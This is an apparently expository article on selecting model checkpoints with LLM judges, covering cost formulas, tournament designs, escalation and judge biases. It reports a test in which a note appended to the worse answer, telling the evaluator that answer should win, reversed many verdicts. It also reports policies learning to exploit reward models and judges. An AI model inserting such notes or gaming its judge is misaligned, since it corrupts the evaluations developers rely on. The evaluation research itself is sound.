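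The win rate when the test stops is too high on average, because a lucky streak ends the test sooner. With a 20% stake, 17 straight wins would end the test with a measured win rate of 100%. Early stopping can identify the better model, but the developer still needs a fixed number of fresh prompts to estimate how much better it is.

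## What it costs next to reward-model scoring

At November 2026 prices, scoring the developer's eight candidates with a reward model costs about \$1.40. Comparing them in pairs costs from \$1.70 to several hundred dollars, depending on the judge and the number of pairs it reads.

The same formula covers both methods:

$$C = A\,g + R\,r + J\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + H\,h + F.$$

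The models write $A$ answers at a cost of $g$ each. The reward model makes $R$ passes at $r$ each, reading one prompt and one answer per pass. In each of $J$ calls, the judge reads $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes $t_{\text{out}}$, at prices of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token. People supply $H$ labels at $h$ each, and $F$ covers one-off costs such as training the reward model.

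### The running example in dollars

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each answer has 500, and the judge's instructions have 200. The reward model then processes 700 tokens per pass, and a pairwise judge processes 1,400 per call. The judge generates about 20 tokens if it gives only a verdict and about 500 if it reasons first.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) gives these list prices per million input and output tokens: \$0.10 and \$0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5, \$2 and \$12 for GPT-5.6, and \$4 and \$20 for Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT-5.6 price is an assumption, because the service did not state which tier it supplied. Jev, TypeSafe's judge that returns probabilities instead of text, is cheaper. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports paying \$0.042 per million input tokens for it and nothing for output.

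The developer's own models have no list price. Suppose they cost as much per token as Haiku, and that the reward model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Writing 4,000 answers then costs \$1.08 and scoring them costs \$0.28, for a total of \$1.36. The pairwise totals, including the answers and an order swap for every pair, are as follows:

| Judge | Per 1,000 calls | Shared reference (4,500 answers, 8,000 calls) | Round robin (4,000 answers, 28,000 calls) |
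|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | \$0.06 | \$1.69 | \$2.73 |
| Haiku 5.5, verdict only | \$0.15 | \$2.42 | \$5.28 |
| GPT-5.6, verdict only | \$3.04 | \$25.54 | \$86.20 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | \$8.80 | \$71.62 | \$247.48 |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | \$15.60 | \$126.02 | \$437.88 |

These estimates may be a little high for the reasoning judges. In Subramanian's logs, GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost \$1.80 to \$6.76 per 1,000 judgments, depending on the benchmark.

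The choice of judge affects cost much more than the choice between a shared reference and a round robin. Li and colleagues found a 277-fold range in price among 13 hosted judges, from \$0.044 per 1,000 judgments for Jev to \$12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-6 Astra and was about a point more accurate across three public benchmarks.

Reasoning is often worth the extra computation. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a small judge, Qwen3 4B, on RewardBench in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Letting it reason before its verdict raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took eight times as much, because the judge had to process them on every call. On safety questions, however, a written rubric worked better than reasoning and added only about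 a quarter to the computation. For a developer who pays by the token, reasoning will increase the bill more than 1.8-fold, because it adds output tokens, which cost six times as much as input tokens on GPT-5.6.

### When the answers cost more than the verdicts

With a shared reference and order swaps, each prompt needs nine answers and 16 judge calls. Generating the answers costs more than judging them if each answer costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a judge call. A round robin needs eight answers and 56 calls per prompt, which raises that threshold to seven times.

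Candidates that reason at length easily reach the first threshold. Suppose each writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer and costs as much to run as GPT-5.6, so that an answer costs about 12.6 cents. Reward-model scoring then costs \$506, nearly all of it for generating the candidates' answers. The shared-reference comparison, with GPT-5.6 as a reasoning judge, costs \$639, only a quarter more. Almost half of the difference pays for the reference policy's 500 answers, which the developer can store and reuse.

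That calculation assumes the judge reads only the final answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that plan trips and write research reports, and its judge also reads each model's reasoning and tool use. Doing the same here would add 20,000 input tokens to every call and \$320 to the bill.

### One-off costs

Training a reward model can cost more than years of checkpoint comparisons. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to reason about an answer and then score it. They used 18,774 labelled answers and 128 H200 GPUs. At an assumed \$3 per GPU-hour, each hour of training would cost \$384, over five times as much as 8,000 verdicts from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. An ordinary reward model, which only outputs a number, is usually smaller and cheaper to train.

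The developer may have to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Meta's team did this for Llama 2. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results when they trained the reward model on answers from the same policy it would later score. That policy averaged 43.4% on five mathematics competitions. When they trained the reward model on other models' answers, the policy reached only 40.4% to 41.1%, slightly worse than the 41.9% it reached with no reward-model training.

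Many developers pay nothing for a reward model, because they can download a public one or already have one from reinforcement learning. But their candidates have learned to exploit the reward model used in that training.

A judge model needs no training, but the developer should first check its verdicts against human ones. If a person paid \$30 an hour takes three minutes per comparison, 100 human verdicts cost \$150, twice as much as 8,000 verdicts from GPT-5.6. Having people judge all 4,000 pairs would cost \$6,000.

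The check is worth the money because an expensive or confident judge can still be unusable. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 general answers contained made-up claims, without giving the judges a source. The judges agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, though their average stated confidence was over 90%. The most expensive judge did barely better than the others.

### Designs that need fewer comparisons

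Call it a match when two models meet on all 500 prompts in both orders, which takes 1,000 judge calls. The main designs need different numbers of matches:

| Design | Matches for 8 candidates | Judge calls | Matches for 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 7,000 | 31 |
| Shared reference | 8 | 8,000 | 32 |
| Merge sort | up to 17 | up to 17,000 | up to 129 |
| Round robin | 28 | 28,000 | 496 |

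Merge sort splits the candidates into small groups, ranks each group, and merges the rankings. It gives a complete order, which a developer who will keep one model doesn't need. If the preferences contain a cycle, the result can also depend on which pairs are compared. Stopping matches early, as in the betting test, reduces the number of calls in any of these designs.

A knockout is the cheapest design, but one unlucky match can eliminate the best candidate. If the best candidate truly wins 55% of comparisons against every rival, it has a 96% chance of winning all three rounds. If its true win rate is 52%, it has an 81% chance of winning each match and a 54% chance of winning all three.

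The shared reference does worse in the second case. If the seven rivals are exactly as strong as the reference policy and the errors are independent, the best candidate comes first only about 35% of the time, because indirect comparisons are noisier. Correlated errors would raise that figure. But the knockout needs one more match to show whether its winner is better than the production model.

The evidence on whether to seed a knockout appears contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that random draws paired good answers with each other early, which eliminated some of them. They fixed this by first comparing each answer with an anchor answer to the same prompt, then pairing the strongest with the weakest. *SEAL* (2026) similarly uses a judge that needs little compute to sort the answers into rough tiers before the knockout begins. But *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and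 Csató, 2021) found in simulations of sports tournaments that seeding helped only marginally unless the organisers already knew the true ranking unrealistically well. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also reports that early elimination of a strong answer was rarely a problem.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the tournaments' different purposes. Zhang and colleagues use the whole ranking to train a model, so it matters if the second-best answer is eliminated in the first round. A developer who keeps only the winner doesn't need to know which candidate came second, and a candidate that reliably beats all the others will win from any position in the draw.

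Sziklai and colleagues got the most accurate rankings from the Swiss system, which eliminates nobody and pairs competitors with similar records in each round. With eight candidates, three rounds take 12 matches. The Swiss system suits closely matched checkpoints because one unlucky loss hurts a candidate less than it would in a knockout.

The designs also differ in how many matches it takes to add a ninth checkpoint later. A shared reference requires one and a full round robin requires eight. The tournament that Xu and colleagues tested works like a binary search, first matching the new checkpoint with a model near the middle of the ranking and then moving up or down. For a pool of $M$ models including the new one, it takes $\lceil\log_2 M\rceil$ matches, or four in this case.

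### Pairwise verdicts as training rewards

A developer can also use pairwise verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, but then has to pay for them at every training step. Developers usually do this because, as the model improves, answers scored one at a time all get nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of scores that all fall between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. In their tests, the random variation in a judge's scores was about as large as the differences between answers.

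Aggarwal and colleagues compared two pairwise schemes. For each prompt, the policy generates $n$ answers. In the exhaustive scheme, the judge compares every answer with every other in both orders, which takes $n(n-1)$ calls, and an answer's reward is its average score over all its comparisons. In the pivot scheme, the judge compares one randomly chosen answer, the pivot, with each of the others in both orders, which takes $2(n-1)$ calls. The pivot's reward is its average score over all these comparisons. The pivot works like a shared reference, except that it is generated by the policy in training and changes with every prompt.

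They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on everyday chat prompts, with an untrained copy of the same model as the judge. With eight answers per prompt, the results were:

| Reward scheme | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 39.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Each answer scored alone | 8 | 46.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
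| Pivot | 14 | 42.8% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Exhaustive | 56 | 49.2% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

The exhaustive scheme did best on all three tests. The pivot scheme took nearly twice as much computation as scoring each answer on its own and was not clearly better, likely because it compares each answer only with the pivot, which hides small differences between the other answers. Zhang and colleagues found that their seeded knockout came close to the exhaustive ranking. It needs only 28 calls for eight answers.

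With batches of 32 prompts and 1,000 training steps, the exhaustive scheme takes about 1.8 million judge calls, which would cost almost \$16,000 with GPT-5.6 as a reasoning judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored answers singly. *RewardAnything* (2025) compares answers with fewer calls. Its reward model scores all the answers to a prompt in one call, while comparing ten answers in pairs would take 45.

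Running more comparisons does not stop a policy from exploiting the judge. In the experiment that took six times as long, the policy scored well on Arena-Hard partly by learning to write answers that fooled judges.

### Judges that return only probabilities

Jev belongs to a new class of judges called decision models. A decision model reads a question with fixed options, such as "A is better" and "B is better", and returns a probability for each option in one pass, without writing any text. Subramanian tested 14 of them on 11 benchmarks and compared them with Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning.

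The table shows five of the decision models and all the generative judges. JudgeBench consists of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, while the MT-Bench column measures agreement with human votes. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts that a judge reversed when the worse answer ended with a note telling the evaluator that this answer was correct and should win.

| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench | Reversed by the note |
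|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 85.9% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 85.0% | 49.0% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 80.2% | 32.2% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 82.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 83.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | not tested | 1.1% |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | not tested | 0.4% |

The best decision models match GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. They fall well behind the reasoning judges on tasks such as mathematics and code, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct. Advice and summaries are closer to MT-Bench, where all the judges did about equally well, so a cheap judge may be good enough for them.

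An accurate judge can still be swayed by the note. Mercury-Decide and d1-ultra agreed with people equally often, but the note reversed 49.0% of one model's correct verdicts and 0.4% of the other's. A candidate trained against a judge may well have learned to write such text, so a developer should run this test before choosing a decision model. Jev's reversal rate fell to 4.9% when it answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer instead of picking the better one. However, the checklist made DReX-Max more vulnerable to a different trick, a fake system message.

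Subramanian also measured the cost of picking the best of 16 answers to one prompt, using 180 prompts with a single correct answer:

| Method | Correct pick | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, given a model solution | 90.8% | \$0.0051 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 91.2% | \$0.0827 |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.6% | \$0.1308 |

GPT-5.6 and Opus graded each answer separately from 1 to 100. Jev estimated how likely each answer was to agree with the model solution, so none of the three compared answers in pairs.

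Subramanian calls that solution a "reference answer". GPT-5.6 wrote it once per prompt, and Jev treated it as correct, whereas a reference policy's answer is only an opponent and may be wrong. Jev's price is low mostly because all 16 answers share one piece of expensive reasoning. The saving is much smaller for a single pair of answers. With Kev-4B as the judge, the method cost \$4.47 per 1,000 JudgeBench pairs, against \$6.76 for having GPT-5.6 reason about them directly.

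The method also needs a prompt with one right answer. On a set of 300 harder prompts, many of which had no single right answer, 11 of the 14 decision models did worse with the solution than with a checklist. For most of the developer's open-ended prompts, the fair comparison is therefore with decision models that are given no solution. On a wider set of prompts that also included code and instruction-following, the best decision model without a solution picked a correct answer for 79.3% of the prompts, compared with 87.7% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

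### Escalating uncertain cases

A developer can accept a cheap judge's verdict when it is confident and send the other pairs to an expensive judge. Li and colleagues tested this with Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the expensive one. They had Jev judge each pair in both orders, averaged its probabilities, and kept the verdict if the more likely winner had a probability of at least 90%.

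On 1,610 pairs, Jev passed 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs it would have judged wrongly. Together, the two judges were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. They could beat GPT-6 alone because they made different mistakes. The savings depended heavily on the material. On RewardBench, Jev passed on a quarter of the pairs, and the combination cost 27% as much as GPT-6 alone. On JudgeBench, it passed on 65%, and the combination cost 67% as much.

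If $e$ is the share of pairs the cheap judge passes on, the judging cost for $N$ pairs in both orders is

$$2N\,(c_{\text{cheap}}+e\,c_{\text{strong}}).$$

Judging the developer's 4,000 pairs with Jev first and GPT-5.6 with reasoning second costs \$22.65 if $e$ is 31.5% and \$46.23 if it is 65%, instead of \$70.40. The \$46.23 estimate is probably the better guide, because the answers of neighbouring checkpoints are hard to tell apart.

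Developers have to set the threshold using their own prompts. Li and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled pairs and a cautious rule that allows for sampling error. In their tests, the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy was 45% without that allowance and about 5% with it. In one of Subramanian's tests, a threshold set on 78 prompts resulted in no cases from the remaining prompts going to the stronger judge. Accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 90.5% for Opus alone.

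Escalation also can't catch the cheap judge's confident mistakes, because confident verdicts are final. Jev was confidently wrong more often when the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

### Screening first, then comparing the survivors

Another way to save money is to drop weak candidates before paying for the expensive judge:

1. Score all eight candidates cheaply on the selection set.
2. Keep the best three.
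3. Have the expensive judge compare the three with each other, in both orders.

If the reward model does the screening, the first step costs \$1.36, including the answers. The last step takes three matches, or 3,000 calls, and costs \$26.40 with GPT-5.6 as a reasoning judge. The total is \$27.76, less than half the \$71.62 it costs to compare all eight models with a shared reference.

The saving nearly disappears if the candidates reason at length, because most of the money then goes to generating answers, which the screen needs anyway. In that case, the developer can screen on 100 prompts and have only the candidates that pass answer the other 400. This halves the number of answers from 4,000 to 2,000 and their cost from \$506 to \$253.

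The danger is that the best candidate doesn't survive the screen. Suppose that the other seven candidates are equally good, and that each screening score has an independent, normally distributed error. The risk then depends on how far the screen places the best candidate ahead of the others on average, measured in standard deviations of that error:

| Average lead of the best candidate in the screen | Chance of discarding it |
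|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations ahead | 7% |
| 1 ahead | 28% |
| Level | 63% |
| 1 behind | 89% |

The last row applies when the reward model scores the other candidates higher than the best one on average, for example because they learned to exploit it. More screening prompts would then make the best candidate less likely to pass the screen, since it can pass only through random error, which more prompts reduce. More prompts help only when the screen scores the best candidate highest on average.

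Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used a strong public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the first stage of an escalation. They accepted its choice whenever its scores for the two responses were at least four points apart. Compared with using GPT-6 alone, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on RewardBench but fell by 6.7 on JudgeBench, where the reward model was often wrong even when the score gap was large.

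Keeping four survivors lowers the risk in the second row from 28% to 18%. A round robin among the four takes six matches and costs \$52.80, while comparing each with a shared reference costs \$35.20.

A better screen may help more than letting a fourth candidate through. If Jev took no part in training, the candidates can't have been trained to exploit its particular weaknesses. Having Jev compare all eight candidates with the production model costs 33 cents more than using the reward model, including the cost of generating the production model's answers. That difference is too small to justify screening with the reward model used in training.

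A developer who has to use that reward model can limit the damage by taking the top two candidates from each run instead of the top four overall. Otherwise, if the run with the higher learning rate exploited the reward model, its candidates, 5 to 8, might take all four places.

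## How judge errors change the ranking

Random judge errors only increase the number of prompts needed to compare candidates. If the errors favour some candidates over others, the developer may keep the wrong one, and extra prompts won't help.

### The true win rate and the observed one

Treat the human choice on each prompt as correct for now, and ignore ties. The judge's *sensitivity* is the chance that it recognises a true win of the candidate. Its *specificity* is the chance that it recognises a true win of the reference policy. A candidate with true win rate $w$ collects observed wins on the prompts it truly wins, when the judge is right, and on the prompts it truly loses, when the judge is wrong. Adding these gives

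$$w_{\text{obs}}=\text{sens}\cdot w+(1-\text{spec})(1-w)=(1-\text{spec})+(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)\,w.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the true rate of a disease from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula expresses the judge's reported win rate as a linear function of the true win rate. The intercept, 1 − specificity, is the win rate the judge would give a candidate that truly lost every comparison. The slope is the share of any true difference in win rate that remains in the judge's reported win rates.

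Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, so the judge is wrong a quarter of the time whichever response is better. A true win rate of 60% then appears as 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 55%. If the judge makes the same errors on every candidate, the gaps between candidates halve but their order stays the same. Smaller gaps take more comparisons to detect. A fixed test with 80% power needs 196 comparisons to detect a win rate of 60% and 785, about four times as many, to detect one of 55%. In general, the number of comparisons grows roughly as one over the square of the slope, which is 0.5 in this example. An error rate of 10% in both directions multiplies the number by about 1.6, and an error rate of 40% multiplies it by 25.

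Lopsided errors also preserve the ranking if they are the same for every candidate, but they distort the comparison with the reference policy. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that misses 10% of true successes and wrongly credits 30% of failures. Its verdicts overstate every true rate below 75% and understate every rate above it. A candidate exactly level with the production model would appear to win 60% of the time, and the developer might switch models without gaining any improvement.

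The same formula works for ties if each counts as half a win. When the candidate's answer is truly better, a judge that reports a win 60% of the time, a tie 30% and a loss 10% has a sensitivity of 75%.

### A reversal

The ranking is sure to be right only if the judge's error rates are the same for every candidate. Suppose candidate A is better than candidate B, but B writes longer answers and the judge is biased towards length. The judge will then correctly score a larger share of B's true wins than of A's, and will also count more of B's losses as wins, so B can rank above A.

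| | True win rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 58% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Candidate B | 52% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 61% |

The judge's errors have turned a six-point lead for A into a seven-point lead for B. Its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this reversal, because it is right on 75% of A's prompts and 75.4% of B's. The slope is 0.5 for both models, and only the direction of the judge's mistakes differs.

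More prompts make the wrong choice more certain. If the two candidates' verdicts are independent, the chance of picking A is as follows:

| Prompts | With a perfect judge | With this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 16% |
| 500 | 97% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 99.99% | below 0.001% |

Adding prompts reduces the margin of error, but the estimate still centers on the wrong figure. When two candidates have the same slope, the observed gap is the slope times the true gap, plus the difference in their rates of unearned wins. Here the judge reduces A's six-point lead to three, but B's rate of unearned wins is ten points higher than A's, so B appears to lead by seven points.

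Real judges treat models differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers from two small models as right or wrong. On biology questions, the slope for Mistral Large was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is close to guessing. On mathematics, Mistral Large treated the two models more alike, but its verdicts still put them 4.6 points apart in the wrong order, when their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points.

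*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with win rates. Confidence intervals based on GPT-5.2's raw verdicts almost always contained the win rate from human labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never did for Qwen3-235B. Intervals based on GPT-4o-mini's raw verdicts never contained it for either model.

Judges can mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have made the same mistake, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Each judge in the paper overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones. If a developer's candidates have become more accurate than the judge, it will therefore probably miss some of their improvement.

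### Position

Position bias is a judge's preference for the answer shown first or the one shown last. Zheng and colleagues measured it in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the team warned that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate.

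Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges for *Judging the Judges*. Position bias varied widely between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers, but little on the length of the prompt and answers. Comparisons of neighbouring checkpoints are likely to show this bias because their answers tend to be similar in quality.

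Judging each pair in both orders removes the shift caused by answer position, but it still pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality on 30% of prompts and is right on the rest. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% appears at 72% if its answers always come first and at 42% if they always come second. Judging both orders turns the 30% into ties, and counting each tie as half a win puts the candidate at 57%. Assigning positions at random also gives 57% on average and takes half as many calls, but the result is noisier.

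If every candidate's response is shown in the same position relative to the reference policy's, position bias mostly shifts their win rates in the same direction. It is more likely to change the ranking when one candidate appears first more often than another, which can happen when a developer adds checkpoints later using a different script.

### Length

Length bias distorts a ranking more because some candidates consistently write longer answers than others. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list, which added no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%.

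GPT-4 Turbo, the successor to GPT-4, was still easy to sway as a judge in ordinary use. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of its own answers. They then tested GPT-4 Turbo itself against those standard answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible, although the model's abilities were the same.

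Their remedy is a logistic regression that estimates how much of each verdict comes from length and then removes that part. For candidate $m$, reference policy $b$ and prompt $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted chance of a win is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms measure each model's general strength, and $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the reference policy. The middle term measures the effect of length. It divides the length difference by its standard deviation and applies tanh, so each further increase in length matters less. To get the length-controlled win rate, the developer sets the middle term to zero and averages the resulting predictions over all prompts.

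Suppose $\theta_m-\theta_b=0.1$, $\phi_{m,b}=0.6$, and the prompt term is zero. If the candidate's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference answers, the length term adds $0.6\times0.76=0.46$, and the predicted win rate is 63.6%. Without the length term it is 52.5%, so most of the candidate's apparent lead comes from length.

After this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked to be concise or detailed. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 with short answers climbed 20 places, while a Mistral model tuned with DPO, which submitted the best of 16 answers as picked by a ranking model, dropped eight. Open models tuned on preferences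 fell furthest, which suggests that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers, intentionally or not.

The regression can be gamed too. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were good and about as long as the reference. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the model's win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

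A harder problem is that extra length is sometimes useful. If candidate B's answers are longer because they include a warning that users need, setting the length term to zero may remove credit that B deserves. The regression estimates who would win if the answers were equally long, and the developer has to decide whether that is the right comparison. It is sensible to report win rates both with and without the length adjustment. If the two rates rank the candidates differently, the developer should have people read the pairs in which the longer answer won.

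A developer with eight candidates can fit a smaller version to the 4,000 verdicts. Its estimates of prompt difficulty will be rough, because each prompt has only eight verdicts, whereas AlpacaEval had verdicts on more than 120 models.

### Family

Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. The team thought it had too little data to draw a conclusion.

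This bias is hard to measure because a strong judge may prefer its own answers when they are better. The usual measure is the gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and the scores it gives to others. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that this gap mixes bias with real differences in quality. They instead compare the judge's scores with a separate estimate of each answer's quality.

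The effect of judge errors can be too small to change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same order, though the models differed so much in strength that they were easy to rank. Mistral Large gave itself a 45.5% win rate against the reference policy, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave higher win rates to the other models that lost to the reference policy, as a judge with more random error would.

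Removing the model's name is not enough to hide the source of an answer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced a judge's preference for its own answers, but the preference came back when they removed most of the stylistic differences. They suspect that judges can recognise their own work by its content as well as its wording.

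For fine-tuned candidates, the more likely problem is that training has made them resemble the judge. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour related "student" models, which are models trained on data that another model wrote, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously identified biases. If all eight candidates learned from the same data, the judge probably favours them about equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the developer is choosing among data mixtures, and the judge's family wrote half of one mixture and none of another, the judge may favour the candidate trained on the first for reasons unrelated to users' preferences. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the training data.

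### Are pairwise verdicts more reliable than single scores?

These biases bear on the common claim that judges are more reliable when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested it on two kinds of pairs. One set, from MT-Bench, contained 1,131 ordinary pairs with human preferences. The other, from a benchmark called LLMBar, contained 319 adversarial pairs in which one answer looked better but did not follow the instructions. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with people:

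| Judge | Ordinary pairs, graded singly | Ordinary pairs, compared | Adversarial pairs, graded singly | Adversarial pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison did better than single grading in every row for ordinary pairs but worse in every row for adversarial pairs. The loss on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest, so it may be even smaller for current judges. Part of the gain on ordinary pairs probably comes from ties in the single grades, as on PersEvalBench.

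The researchers read 100 wrong verdicts that included the judge's written reasoning, and in 64 of them the reasoning correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge went on to choose. They therefore had the judge write notes on each answer separately, then read both sets of notes before comparing the answers. GPT-4o mini's agreement rose from 68.0% to 78.1% on adversarial pairs but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% on ordinary pairs. The developer can reuse an answer's notes in every comparison, so eight candidates and a reference policy would need 4,500 sets of notes for 500 prompts, however many pairs the judge compares.

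Besides its test of added distracting features, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* used pairs of answers designed to be equally good. Both answers followed every formatting instruction, and the judges were asked to check only the formatting. When they scored each answer separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. The other verdicts had to depend on something irrelevant to the task. The researchers then rewrote the answers of three low-ranked models in a more assertive tone, which moved those models sharply up the pairwise ranking and affected the single-score ranking much less. The four judges were open models from 2024, two of them very small.

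Whether a judge ranks whole models better by comparing answers or by scoring them singly depends on the judge's strength. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 systems with 12 judges and compared the results with Chatbot Arena. On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-70B reached a Kendall's tau of 0.82 by comparing answers and 0.48 by averaging single scores. GPT-4o did slightly better with single scores, at 0.87 against 0.80.

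Much of the weaker judges' ranking error came from averaging their scores. They gave nearly every answer a similar score, so the small differences between systems disappeared in the mean. On another set of prompts, Llama-3.1-70B's tau was 0.40 with mean scores. Converting the same scores into a win or loss on each prompt raised it to 0.73, close to the 0.76 from direct comparison. Asking for pairwise verdicts on a five-point scale, from "much worse" to "much better", lowered tau to about 0.37.

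Pairwise verdicts are therefore more reliable for ordinary answers and judges of modest ability, and less reliable when one answer has been optimized to appeal. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can produce such answers. The risk is small for a developer comparing supervised checkpoints, but one comparing models from long reinforcement learning runs should at least have the judge take notes on each answer before choosing between them.

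### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the November 2026 study whose five judges ranked the same nine systems so differently, is the most direct recent test of how changing the judge affects a ranking. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts they would use. The 4,000 comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, excluded ties, and covered 33 pairings of the systems. Each comparison had one user's vote, and every judge read it in both orders. The researchers expected the judges to disagree with users on many single comparisons but still rank the systems in nearly the same order, with a median tau above 0.8.

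The median was 0.667. Leaving out the worst judge raised it only to 0.778.

| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Cohen's kappa with single votes | Clear conclusions that matched people's | Extra credit for Anthropic's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 0.20 | 15 of 17 | +10.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 0.22 | 17 of 19 | +7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 0.27 | 22 of 23 | −10.4 |
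| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 0.05 | 7 of 14 | +24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 0.30 | 22 of 23 | −11.0 |

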